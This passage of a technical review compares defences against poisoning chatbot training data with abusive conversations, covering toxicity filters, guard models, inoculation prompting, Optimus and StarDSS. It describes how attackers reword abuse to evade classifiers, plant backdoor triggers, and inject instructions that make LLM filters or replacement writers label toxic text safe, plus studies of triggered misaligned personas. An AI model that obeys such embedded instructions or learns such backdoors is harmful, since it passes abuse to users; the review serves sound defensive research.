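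Perspective did slightly better than Weeks and colleagues' own filter in every row of this table, after doing worse in most rows of the previous one. For this table, they had retrained the classifier that measures RTR on examples of reworded abuse, so it was no longer identical to their filter. The reversal suggests that some of their filter's earlier lead came from being scored by an identical classifier.

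Another possible reason is that the stand-in resembled one filter more than the other. Hartmann and colleagues note that Unitary's open classifier, Detoxify, was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions. The Wikipedia comments used to train Weeks and colleagues' filter came from one of them. The attacker had no access to the filter but practised on a classifier trained on data from the same competition. A filter trained on private data might be harder to fool, though Perspective, whose training data is private, still let plenty of toxicity through.

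Rewording the toxic messages barely restored BlenderBot's backdoor, raising its RTR on triggered inputs from 0.02% to only 2.78%. Weeks and colleagues say the increase was small because only 16.5% of the reworded messages fooled the developer's classifier, but this can't be the whole explanation. If 16.5% of the 7,200 toxic replies got through, about 1,200 reached the training data. The undefended backdoor attack on 5% of threads added about as many toxic replies, with their original wording, and reached an RTR of 28.40%. Perhaps the messages that got through were also the mildest and so had less effect on the chatbot. The attacker used a standard rewording tool with its default settings, and a better tool would presumably do more damage.

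Larger language models may be harder to fool by rewording. Cheruvu and colleagues used Llama-2-Chat as a toxicity classifier. The attacker knew the classifier's instructions but not which version of the model it used, and had another language model rewrite the toxic text to evade detection. This cut the classifier's recall by less than 3%. The attacks on the small classifiers used a different rewriting method, so the comparison is rough, and Cheruvu and colleagues say the rewritten samples weren't very effective.

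A filter made from a language model may obey instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. When the attacker added a plain instruction to call the text safe, recall rose by about 3%, because the developer's instructions came after the text and overrode the attacker's. Cheruvu and colleagues estimate that recall would have dropped by about 38% without this ordering. An attacker with full access to the classifier could search for the most misleading string of characters, which cut recall by 52% even with this ordering. Someone who only talks to a chatbot wouldn't normally have that access, but might if the developer uses a public model with published instructions.

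### Toxic language the filter doesn't know

An attacker doesn't have to disguise abuse of a kind the filter never learned to recognise. To test this, Weeks and colleagues trained another filter only on the comments labelled as insults in their Wikipedia dataset. Its recall was 70.05% on the abuse aimed at DD-BART and 59.76% on the abuse aimed at BlenderBot, compared with about 96% for the filter trained on every category.

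A fall from 96% to 70% means that the filter misses nine times as much. About 5,400 of the 18,000 toxic pairs would reach DD-BART, as many as in an undefended attack on 9% of threads. An undefended attack on 10% of threads gave an RTR of 37.80% on toxic inputs, so a filter that catches 70% of abusive messages could leave DD-BART more than half as toxic as it would be with no filter.

This was also a mild mismatch, because insults overlap with most other abuse and all the comments came from one website. Differences between languages can be much larger. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

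Cheruvu and colleagues compared classifiers on the offensive and specialised data from their attacks. They used Llama-2-Chat as a classifier without further training, to reuse what it learned when Meta trained it to refuse harmful requests. They showed it a context-response pair, asked whether it would be safe to write the next turn, and labelled the pair toxic if "no" had at least half of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

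The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best Llama-2-Chat models averaged 90.3% over the two datasets, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective. Nearly all the difference was in recall. More than 99% of the pairs the two services flagged were toxic, but they flagged only 52% to 64% of the toxic pairs.

Safety training seems to matter more than size. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model without the same safety training, averaged about 71%, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat did worse than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The 90.3% is somewhat inflated because it combines the best model size for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, and because the harmless half of the test was crowdworkers' small talk, which is easy to tell apart from abuse.

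The two services did worst on replies that ignore signs that a user is in distress. OpenAI's service caught 36.52% of them and Perspective caught 19.65%. These replies may contain no offensive words. A cheerful change of subject, for example, is harmful only because of what the user has just said, and Perspective was designed to score short texts in isolation. Using both services would catch at most 56% of these replies, and only if they never caught the same one.

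Reading the context helps a filter only if that context shows the user's distress. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) points out that risk can emerge over the course of a conversation, while most tests put it into a single message. A filter that sees only the last three turns may therefore miss what makes a reply callous.

OpenAI has since released a newer moderation model, but it is also unreliable at detecting distress. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), a study by the maker of a rival filter, tested the model on 1,800 messages. The model caught 92 of the 131 messages about self-harm and wrongly flagged 286 others. A guardrail from NVIDIA caught 110 but wrongly flagged 793. These figures don't measure how well either model judges replies, but a filter that misses distress in a message is unlikely to detect that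 a reply ignores it.

This type of poisoning is mainly a risk from two-sided attackers, since a one-sided attacker can't reply directly to a distressed message. Some dialogues poisoned by two-sided attackers contain no toxic words.

A filter that doesn't need examples of toxic language could avoid the mismatch. Weeks and colleagues suggest looking for abrupt changes in a conversation, or using a trusted, non-toxic chatbot to estimate the probability of each response and dropping the improbable ones. They didn't test either idea. Both would presumably also discard data from honest users who change the subject or say something unusual, and the trusted chatbot would have to predate the attack.

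### Filtering is not enough on its own

Cheruvu and colleagues ran the best test of filtering with imperfect classifiers. They used each classifier to filter the poisoned datasets from their attacks on BlenderBot, BART and Llama-2-Chat, then fine-tuned the models on what was left. The offensive dataset had 12,000 toxic pairs out of 40,000, as in the worked example, and the specialised one had 2,200 out of 22,000. The table gives RTRs on toxic contexts, in per cent.

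| Training data | BlenderBot, offensive | BART, offensive | Llama-2-Chat, offensive | BlenderBot, specialised | BART, specialised | Llama-2-Chat, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 4.6 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 13.1 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| Poisoned, no filter | 14.2 | 22.8 | 50.8 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat as filter | 6.5 | 12.6 | 28.2 | 42.6 | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| OpenAI as filter | 9.6 | 15.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 53.0 |
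| Perspective as filter | 8.3 | 12.5 | 29.0 | 52.5 | 67.7 | 51.7 |

No filter brought any model back to its unpoisoned level, even though the attacker in this experiment didn't try to evade the filters. BlenderBot came closest on offensive language, with a rate of 6.5% after filtering compared with 4.6% without poisoning. Llama-2-Chat, the only one of the three that resembles a modern assistant, stayed at 28.2% or more, over three times its unpoisoned rate.

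The specialised results are more worrying. Based on its measured recall of 83%, Llama-2-Chat would have let through fewer than 400 of the 2,200 toxic pairs, or about 2% of the remaining data. Yet the models still gave toxic replies to between 42.6% and 52.1% of toxic contexts. Removing more than four-fifths of the toxic pairs reduced toxic replies by only about a quarter to two-fifths. At this injection rate, a filter would have to be almost perfect to make the chatbot safe.

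Recall doesn't fully predict how well a filter works, though. On the offensive data, Llama-2-Chat missed about 1,700 toxic pairs and Perspective about 5,700, yet the resulting RTRs were nearly the same. Perspective may catch the most blatant abuse, and blatant abuse may cause most of the toxicity the chatbot learns. The measurement could also be responsible. Cheruvu and colleagues tuned the classifier that measures RTR to avoid false alarms, and it catches only about 60% of toxic replies. If those are mostly the blatant ones, a filter that removes blatant abuse will look better than it is.

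Developers should therefore test a chatbot retrained on the filtered data, as well as checking the filter's own scores, and should combine filtering with another defense. Filtering is still a sensible first step because it reduced toxicity in all of these tests. Cheruvu and colleagues saw hardly any loss in conversation quality, and they scored 22,000 pairs with Llama-2-Chat in 23 minutes on two graphics processors.

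### Replacing Perspective

Developers who rely on Perspective need a replacement because the service will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw has taken no new requests for access since February and won't help users migrate to another tool.

Perspective had drawbacks as a filter even before this. Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a large set of prompts with a later version and found that 49% fewer were labelled toxic. If a filter changes that much between two rounds of dialogue-based learning, the developer can't tell whether users have become more polite or the filter has become more lenient. OpenAI's moderation service carries a similar risk because OpenAI can swap the model without changing the name developers use to call it. A model that developers download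 and run themselves doesn't change unless they change it.

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, but Hartmann and colleagues warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the intent. It would also be a poor choice against the attacker described above, who practised on Unitary's classifier. Detoxify will usually miss abuse that the attacker has already reworded to get past it.

The main alternatives are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a message or reply is safe. They include Meta's Llama Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Most are too slow or expensive for some live services, but this matters less for training data, which the developer can score overnight.

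The most relevant benchmark for abusive users is ToxicChat, a collection of real messages that people sent to a public chatbot. Its creators found that classifiers trained on social media did much worse on these messages. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) compared their own classifier with several guard models on ToxicChat's toxicity labels. Of the guard models, Nemotron had a macro F1 of 0.85 and Qwen3Guard 0.80. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for toxic and harmless messages, so it can look good partly because most harmless messages are easy to recognise.

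*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports much lower scores for the unsafe messages alone: 0.51 for Nemotron, 0.30 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.26 for Llama Guard 4. The choice of measure can't fully explain the gap, because a macro F1 of 0.85 implies an F1 of at least 0.70 on the toxic messages, even with a perfect score of 1 on the rest. The two papers must have used different labels, settings or thresholds, so a developer who had read only one of them would judge the same model very differently.

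Llama Guard also does poorly on harmful replies. In *RealGuard* (2026), versions 3 and 4 each caught about 53% of them, roughly Perspective's recall on offensive language. Qwen3Guard had an F1 of about 81%, and the Llama Guards 65%. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which averages over a slightly different set of benchmarks, puts Qwen3Guard at about 84%, OpenAI's open guard model at 81% and the largest ShieldGemma at 66%. These benchmarks mostly contain answers to dangerous requests, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model would recognise bullying.

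The ranking of guard models changes when they classify whole conversations. *Defensive M2S* (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on full conversations and tested them on multi-turn attacks. Nemotron caught 99.0% of the unsafe conversations, Llama Guard 75.1% and Qwen3Guard only 54.9%. Compressing each conversation into a short list before training raised Qwen3Guard's share to 93.8% with one list format and lowered it to 33.6% with another. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard were both nearly perfect on machine-written conversations. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard still ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 99.7% of the time, but Llama Guard did so only 69.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

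Qwen3Guard and Nemotron look like better starting points than Llama Guard, but published scores can't replace a test on the developer's own conversations. That test should use messages written by real people, because a weak filter can look perfect on machine-written ones.

An evaluation of the filter should also examine what it discards. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, and that models trained on data filtered this way understand those communities less well. Lowering the threshold to catch more abuse would also discard more of these conversations. A false alarm rate of 2% discards very little data overall, but it could remove much of what the chatbot would have learned from a small group of users.

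## Training on poisoned conversations without learning the toxicity

A filter deletes the toxic pairs it catches, so the model never learns that such replies are wrong, and the pairs it misses go into training with little to counteract them. Several defences instead try to make use of suspect pairs by labelling the replies, adding an instruction to the context, or replacing the text, which changes what the model learns from them. Most still rely on a classifier to find these pairs, so their effectiveness depends heavily on how much harm the missed pairs do.

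### Labelling toxic replies instead of deleting them

ATCON, short for attribute conditioning, keeps every context-reply pair in the training data. The developer runs a toxicity classifier on each reply and adds the matching control token (a short label meaning "toxic" or "clean") to the start of the context. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual.

After deployment, the software puts the clean label in front of every context and never uses the toxic one. This should prevent abuse if the model has learned to produce it only after the toxic label.

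Weeks and colleagues tested ATCON alongside their filters, using their own classifier for the labels. These are the RTRs in per cent, with 30% of threads poisoned.

| Chatbot and test inputs | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| DD-BART, clean | 0.08 | 7.26 |
| DD-BART, toxic | 6.62 | 33.52 |
| DD-BART, triggered (varied abuse) | 0.00 | 47.46 |
| BlenderBot, clean | 0.00 | 1.70 |
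| BlenderBot, toxic | 2.06 | 16.44 |
| BlenderBot, triggered (repetitive abuse) | 0.04 | 3.34 |

ATCON completely stopped the backdoor on DD-BART when the attacker didn't adapt. When the attacker reworded the abuse to get past classifiers, the backdoor worked on 47.46% of triggered inputs, not far below the 61.56% without a defence.

The failure comes from wrong labels. If the classifier misses an abusive reply, ATCON labels that reply clean, and the model learns to produce abuse when given the clean label. The developer uses that label in deployment to get non-toxic replies.

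ATCON and a filter sort the data in the same way and differ only in what they do with the flagged pairs. The pairs labelled clean therefore contain the same share of toxic pairs as the filtered data would. The chatbots were also about equally toxic. All twelve RTRs in the table are within 3.2 points of the result of the filter that used the same classifier.

Training on labelled abuse therefore seems not to have helped the chatbots. ATCON also teaches the model to produce abuse when given the other control token, so users must not be able to type that token. On this evidence, there is little reason to prefer ATCON to deleting the flagged pairs.

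### Asking for the toxicity during training

Inoculation prompting does not need a classifier. The developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training contexts, fine-tunes on the unchanged replies, and omits the instruction when the model is deployed. Two groups developed the idea independently in 2025 and published papers with the same main title. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inoculation Prompting* that methods such as control tokens need labelled data, while theirs needs only a plain-language description of the behaviour.

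Instructing a model to be rude while fine-tuning it on toxic conversations can help keep it polite when the instruction is absent. For each token of the reply, fine-tuning raises that token's score in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gave it. A polite chatbot might give an insulting word a probability of 1%, so the increase is proportional to 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 60%, the increase is proportional to only 0.40, so training is likely to have less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction.

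Wichers and colleagues tried this on toxic replies, which maktheir experiment the most relevant one for chatbots. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit forum where people argue about each other's opinions. Four of the five inoculation instructions made the model less harassing than training it normally and asking for good behaviour once deployed. Instructions to be "very mean" worked better than milder ones, while an instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation service failed. Across all the instructions tried on this data, those that drew more harassment from the original model tended to protect better (correlation 0.69), so a developer can screen candidate instructions before training.

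A developer who can't tell which conversations are poisoned would have to add the instruction to all of them, including the polite ones. Wichers and colleagues tested the effect of adding it to clean data. They found no significant loss on the tasks they were training for, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens over longer training, which would be a problem for a chatbot that is retrained every few weeks.

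In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied why inoculation works. They fine-tuned another seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on "evil" answers, in which the assistant recommends manipulation and cruelty, and had a language model score the result from 0 to 100 (higher is worse). The model scored 91.7 without a defence and 31.6 with inoculation. On a milder version of the data, inoculation lowered the score from 34.3 to 2.0. Random sentences and neutral instructions hardly helped, so making the training context different from the deployment context isn't enough.

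Inoculation made the evil text easier for the model to predict, as the explanation above requires. It also nearly eliminated the part of the training signal that pushes the model's internal activations towards evil. But when Grant and colleagues removed this part of the signal directly, inoculation still protected the model, so the mechanism isn't fully understood.

They also found that inoculation can block harmless lessons along with the harmful one. This matters for a chatbot because the harmless lessons are the reason to train it on conversations. When every evil answer was also in capital letters, an undefended model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals after training, and an inoculated one wrote 54.8%. The inoculated model's training used one of three instructions, picked at random for each example. A single fixed instruction protected better but suppressed the capitals even more. Their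 training also covered the user's text, which made this side effect stronger.

The other limitation is that inoculation helps little once the model has learned the trait. Grant and colleagues continued to train an evil model on evil data, and the three-instruction version of inoculation lowered its final score by only 0.7 points compared with no defence. Single instructions did somewhat better in other tests, but the improvement was modest. If a chatbot has already been through one round of poisoned training, inoculating the next round will probably not repair it. Preventative steering, a related method that adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards, lowered the score by 61 points in the same test.

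### The trait may still be there

Inoculation in a sense teaches a model to misbehave on request, so other requests might also bring out the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that they can, even when they don't ask for anything bad.

One of their experiments resembles a poisoned dialogue dataset. They mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 in which the assistant gives personal details matching Hitler's biography. The 90 shared an unusual formatting instruction, which acts as a trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name with the trigger present. Inoculating with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying largely solved this, as long as the model had no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot). But the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation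 instruction was used as the system prompt. It was also substantial when the system prompt told the model to be funny when roleplaying, and even when it told the model never to adopt unexpected characters.

The results varied a lot between training runs, and when the inoculation instruction was worded differently, only prompts very similar to that instruction brought out the persona. The results therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it will. Still, almost every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, and a developer who tested the model without one would have missed the problem.

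Dialogue-based learning may be especially exposed, because the target replies come from users. Dubiński and colleagues compared training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions with training it on another model's. When they tested it with the inoculation instruction, it gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. When the instructions were only similar, the model trained on its own answers behaved well. Of two other models, only one benefited from training on its own answers.

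In September 2026, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues confirmed in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that unwanted behaviour leaks out under prompts that don't ask for it, across six combinations of model and trait. To reduce this leakage, they left some examples uninoculated. They took a set of examples known to be clean, 5% of the data, repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training run, and paired it with varied ordinary prompts. All other examples kept the inoculation instruction. This greatly reduced the leakage, and the models retained more of what they were supposed to learn.

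The remedy again requires developers to identify clean examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that leakage rose substantially when bad examples were put into the clean set, but changed little when clean examples were inoculated unnecessarily. A developer can therefore treat every doubtful conversation as toxic and use only a small set that is almost certainly clean, such as dialogues written by staff. Anyone could still elicit the trait by asking for it outright. Replacing half of the bad replies under the inoculation instruction with clean ones weakened this behaviour by roughly half.

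None of these studies tested the defence against a hostile data supplier who knew about it. The closest is a backdoor experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the other paper that introduced the method. The dataset had 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the request and 6,000 of secure code without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on this data made the model hostile on all sorts of topics whenever the trigger appeared. An instruction that the assistant is evil "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt" largely disabled the backdoor, even though it didn't name the trigger or mark the poisoned examples. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

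This result is promising for a developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find it. However, the researchers built the attack themselves, so they knew its trigger was an unusual token and could describe it accurately. A real attacker might use an ordinary phrase or a pattern across several turns, which the same description wouldn't fit.

The developer also has to name the toxicity in advance, even though the attacker chooses what kind to inject. A broad description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues used one sentence about a malicious assistant to suppress general hostility from three quite different datasets. Other cases need precise wording. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but did little to reduce the agreement. By analogy, an instruction to be insulting might not stop a chatbot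 from learning to agree with bigots or brush off people in distress.

### Replacing the toxic replies

Optimus, Cheruvu and colleagues' defence, goes back to using a classifier but is designed to reduce the harm from the classifier's mistakes. It has four steps.

1. Llama-2-Chat flags the toxic pairs, as in the filtering tests. The developer can use a different classifier for this step.
2. Optimus keeps the context of each flagged pair and replaces the reply with a harmless one. The replacement is either a canned sentence beginning "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" or an empathetic reply that Llama-2-Chat writes for that context.
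3. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data.
4. A further round of training teaches the chatbot to prefer the harmless replies to the toxic ones they replaced.

The third step already makes a large difference. Cheruvu and colleagues poisoned a Llama-2-Chat chatbot with their specialised data, in which replies are harmful because of the message they answer. Deleting the flagged pairs left the chatbot with an RTR of 44.1% on toxic contexts. Replacing the replies in those pairs with tailored ones instead reduced the RTR to 7.6%.

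Replacement works much better than deletion because it gives the model examples of harmless replies to toxic contexts. The classifier caught about 1,830 of the 2,200 toxic pairs and missed 370. If the developer deletes the 1,830, all the toxic contexts left in the data have toxic replies, because the rest of the data is polite small talk, so the model learns to answer toxic messages with toxic replies. If the developer keeps the 1,830 contexts and gives them harmless replies, only about 17% of toxic contexts have toxic replies. On a real service, honest users would presumably supply some civil replies to abuse, so deletion might do less badly than it did here.

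For BlenderBot and BART, replacement alone brought every RTR below that of an unpoisoned model. It was less reliable on Llama-2-Chat when a weaker classifier chose the pairs, so Cheruvu and colleagues added the last step.

### Teaching the model which reply to prefer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons. Each example consists of a context $c$, a preferred reply and a rejected one. In Optimus, the preferred reply $h$ is the harmless replacement and the rejected reply $a$ is the original toxic one. The method starts by making a frozen copy of the fine-tuned chatbot, $M_{\text{ref}}$, and then adjusts the chatbot $M_\theta$ to minimise the average of this loss:

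$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(h\mid c)}{M_{\text{ref}}(h\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(a\mid c)}{M_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)}\right)$$

The first fraction shows how much more likely the harmless reply has become since the copy was made, and the second shows the same for the toxic reply. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. At the start, the chatbot and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the harmless reply and halves that of the toxic one. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the value that Cheruvu and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.51. The more the chatbot has shifted towards the harmless reply in a comparison, the less that comparison affects the next update, so training concentrates on the contexts where the chatbot still leans towards the toxic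 reply.

A smaller $\beta$ lets the chatbot drift further from its copy. Without the comparison to the copy, a model could lower the loss by making both replies extremely improbable, and lose its ability to hold a normal conversation.

Ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of the replies it trains on. DPO also lowers the probability of toxic replies, using the pairs that the classifier caught. The pairs it missed are never part of a comparison, so the method depends on the model generalising to them from the caught ones. The table shows the RTRs (in per cent) of Llama-2-Chat on toxic contexts when Optimus used tailored replies.

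| Classifier | Offensive, replacement only | Offensive, with DPO | Specialised, replacement only | Specialised, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 7.1 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI | 27.5 | 15.4 | 19.5 | 9.7 |
| Perspective | 14.9 | 6.2 | 16.9 | 7.7 |

Without a defence, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 59.6% of the specialised contexts. The full Optimus method reduced this to 3.2%, below the unpoisoned chatbot's 13.1%, so it also removed some toxicity that the model had before the attack. Of the combinations in the table, only OpenAI's service on offensive language failed to bring the rate below the unpoisoned level, which was 8.8% for that data.

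The method needs both fine-tuning on the replacement replies and DPO. When Cheruvu and colleagues applied DPO without the fine-tuning step first, the specialised RTR was 30.87%.

The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the classifier that measured RTR misses many toxic replies. Cheruvu and colleagues also retrained this classifier with examples of the tailored replies. That should reduce false alarms, but it could make the classifier miss more toxic replies written in the same sympathetic style.

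The averages also understate the most worrying failure, which is ignoring signs of distress. With OpenAI's service as the classifier, the chatbot still did this in 20.44% of the relevant tests under the full method, compared with an overall failure rate of 9.7%. Even a reply that counts as harmless may not help much. A canned "I'm not sure what to say" is a poor answer to somebody who has just mentioned suicide. Tailored replies are better in this respect, and they usually scored higher for coherence.

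Optimus somewhat reduces conversation quality. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real replies, rose from 5.46 for the unpoisoned chatbot to 6.11 on the specialised data, and from 4.27 to 6.22 on the offensive data. Other automatic measures hardly changed, so the chatbot may simply have become less likely to give the same replies as the people in the dataset. Stronger DPO training reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity. The evaluation didn't include people talking to the finished chatbots, which would be a better test of quality.

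The process takes a moderate amount of computing time. For the 22,000 specialised pairs, the classifier took 0.38 hours on two graphics processors, writing the replacements took 1.25 hours, and training took 2.49 hours. Normal fine-tuning took 1.22 hours, so the whole process takes a little over three times as long.

### Attacks on Optimus

An attacker has two natural targets in Optimus, the classifier that flags toxic pairs and the model that writes the replacement replies.

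The strongest attack on the classifier, the misleading string of characters, cut its recall by 52%. The chatbot's final RTR was still only 7.9%, compared with 47.3% when it was trained on the same data without a defence. A filter that lost this much recall would let most of the poisoned data through, but Optimus still caught enough examples to teach the model what to avoid.

The attack on the replacement replies did more damage. The attacker hid instructions in the contexts to make Llama-2-Chat write toxic replacements instead of harmless ones. This succeeded for 10.54% of the contexts, and Optimus then trained the chatbot to prefer those toxic replacements. The RTR was 17.3%, a little above the 13.1% without poisoning but far below the 50.06% without a defense.

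This attack matters because an attacker who controls only one side of the conversation still writes part of the replacement model's context. However, the experiment let the attacker practise on a copy of the defender's model. The canned reply avoids the problem completely because its text doesn't depend on the context. It also did about as well as the tailored replies in the main test, with an RTR of 3.0% on the specialised data. A developer who expects attacks could use canned replies whenever the context looks suspicious.

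Cheruvu and colleagues also claim that Optimus tolerates a classifier that has lost up to 85% of its recall on one type of toxicity. They tested this by weakening the classifier on only one class of the specialised data at a time. The table gives the overall RTR in per cent.

| Recall on the weakened class | Biased opinions | Agreement with toxic remarks | Ignoring distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.6 | 46.0 | 9.8 |
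| 25% | 13.9 | 37.6 | 8.3 |
| 35% | 12.9 | 28.7 | 9.6 |
| 45% | 10.4 | 28.3 | 8.2 |

The claim holds for two of the classes, where the RTR stayed near or below the unpoisoned chatbot's 13.1%. It fails for the largest class, agreement with toxic remarks. For that class, the chatbot still gave toxic replies 46% of the time at 15% recall, and more than twice as often as an unpoisoned one even at 45% recall.

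The size of the class probably matters a great deal. If the classifier misses most of a small class, it still catches most of the poison, and the missed class makes up little of the test. But an attacker who found a type of abuse that the classifier misses would use it in every message, so the 46% is a better guide to what an informed attacker could achieve than the other two columns.

The attack with the character string did little, even though it also cut the classifier's recall by about half. This is probably because the classifier's misses were spread across all three classes, so Optimus still had examples of each to learn from. DPO seems to generalise well from some examples of toxic agreement to others, but less well from bias and callousness to toxic agreement.

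### The test on a chatbot that learns from users

Most of these experiments used ready-made toxic datasets, which only a two-sided attacker could inject in full. Cheruvu and colleagues also tested Optimus against the one-sided attack, using DD-BART and the reworded messages from Weeks and colleagues' adaptive attacker. They compared Optimus with the two-stage filter from the original tests. The table gives RTRs in per cent.

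| Attack and test inputs | No defence | Two-stage filter | Optimus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, triggered | 62.18 | 15.56 | 0.04 |
| Backdoor, clean | 1.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Indiscriminate, toxic | 54.78 | 18.08 | 0.64 |
| Indiscriminate, clean | 13.76 | 1.70 | 0.02 |

These are the best results any defence has achieved against this attack, but the attacker had practised against a small public classifier, not Llama-2-Chat, and had not tried to corrupt the replacement replies. The test therefore shows only that Optimus can handle attacks designed for older filters. Earlier attacks suggest that the RTR would be higher if the attacker knew about Optimus, but this test can't confirm that.

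The size of the model is another limitation. In the main experiments, replacing the replies was enough to protect BART, the model behind DD-BART, so DPO may have contributed little. Optimus's backdoor results come only from this very small chatbot, and larger models can learn a backdoor from a few dozen examples. Testing a one-sided backdoor on a modern assistant, with an attacker who practises against Optimus, would be much more informative.

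### Judging a reply piece by piece

StarDSS, an alternative to Optimus, leaves the text as it is and changes how much the model learns from each part. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token of a reply equally. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a filter has to keep or drop a whole reply, even though the reply may begin with a refusal, turn harmful and end politely.

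StarDSS shows a guard model the reply as it unfolds, a few words at a time. After each chunk the guard model gives the probability $s$ that the reply so far is safe. The loss for each token in the chunk is:

$$s\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}+(1-s)\cdot\lambda\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{stay}}$$

The first term is the normal fine-tuning loss, which makes the model copy the token. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the model for moving away from the predictions it made before fine-tuning. The model therefore copies text that looks safe and keeps its old behaviour where the text looks harmful.

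In the worst case Peng and colleagues tested, all the training data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe answers to only 3.27% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Filtering the data with a guard model raised the share of safe answers to 79.23%, and StarDSS with the same guard model raised it to 89.42%. Scores on tests of general knowledge didn't fall.

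StarDSS also held up better than the filter when the guard model was weak. When a guard model that missed 18% of the harmful examples replaced one that missed 3%, the filter lost 22.88 points and StarDSS lost 3.84. StarDSS also resisted misleading endings that made harmful replies look safe as a whole, because the guard model had already evaluated the earlier parts. In a backdoor demonstration with one fixed trigger, the protected model refused where the unprotected one complied.

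Cheruvu and colleagues got a very different result when they applied StarDSS to Llama-2-Chat, using their specialised data and the recommended settings. The RTR was 54.3%, only slightly below the 59.6% with no defence. They think this happened because the guard model, a version of Llama Guard, couldn't recognise the toxic parts of these replies.

That explanation fits the theory in Peng and colleagues' paper. They prove a limit on how much more harmful a model trained with StarDSS can be than the original. The limit depends on how far the model has moved from the original and on the guard model's worst miss rate, and it is too loose to be useful if the guard model misses nearly everything. When the guard model rates a callous reply as safe, $s$ is close to 1 and StarDSS becomes ordinary fine-tuning.

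The comparison is still unfair. StarDSS training was unstable, with one run failing to converge and another ending with a perplexity of about 229, compared with about 5 for a healthy chatbot. That model had lost most of its ability to converse, and someone trying to make StarDSS work would have adjusted the settings and tried again. Optimus also had a better source of labels, since its classifier caught 83% of the specialised pairs. Determining which training method is better would require giving both the same classifier.

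Even a well-tuned StarDSS may help less in conversation than on long answers. Its advantage over filtering comes from replies that mix safe and unsafe parts, but most abusive chat messages are short and toxic throughout. StarDSS also assumes that the original model is safe. In dialogue-based learning, the original is the previous version of the chatbot, and if an earlier attack got through, the penalty would preserve the harmful behavior it introduced.

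### Rewriting everything

If classifiers are the weak point, a developer can rewrite every training example instead of deciding which ones are suspect. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a method called open-book benign rewriting, in which a language model turns each example into a benign version before fine-tuning. The system searches a collection of harmless texts for the ones most similar to the example and gives them to the model as a guide.

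Halloran and Bhatt tested rewriting against five known backdoor attacks on four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 74.6% without a defence, 30.7% with rewriting, and 40.2% with rewriting but without the harmless examples. They also offer a proof that these examples make a benign result more likely, but it doesn't establish by how much.

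The averages hide large differences between models. The ASR fell from 68.7% to 16.5% on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 84.2% to 44.6% on the eight-billion-parameter Llama, which is still high enough to be a serious problem. Rewriting also made poisoning without a trigger 55% less effective on average.

In a timing test on one attack, rewriting increased the total time for data preparation, training and testing by 38.5%. Optimus had much more overhead, though the two studies used different data and hardware. Halloran and Bhatt report that models trained on rewritten text did no worse on language tasks.

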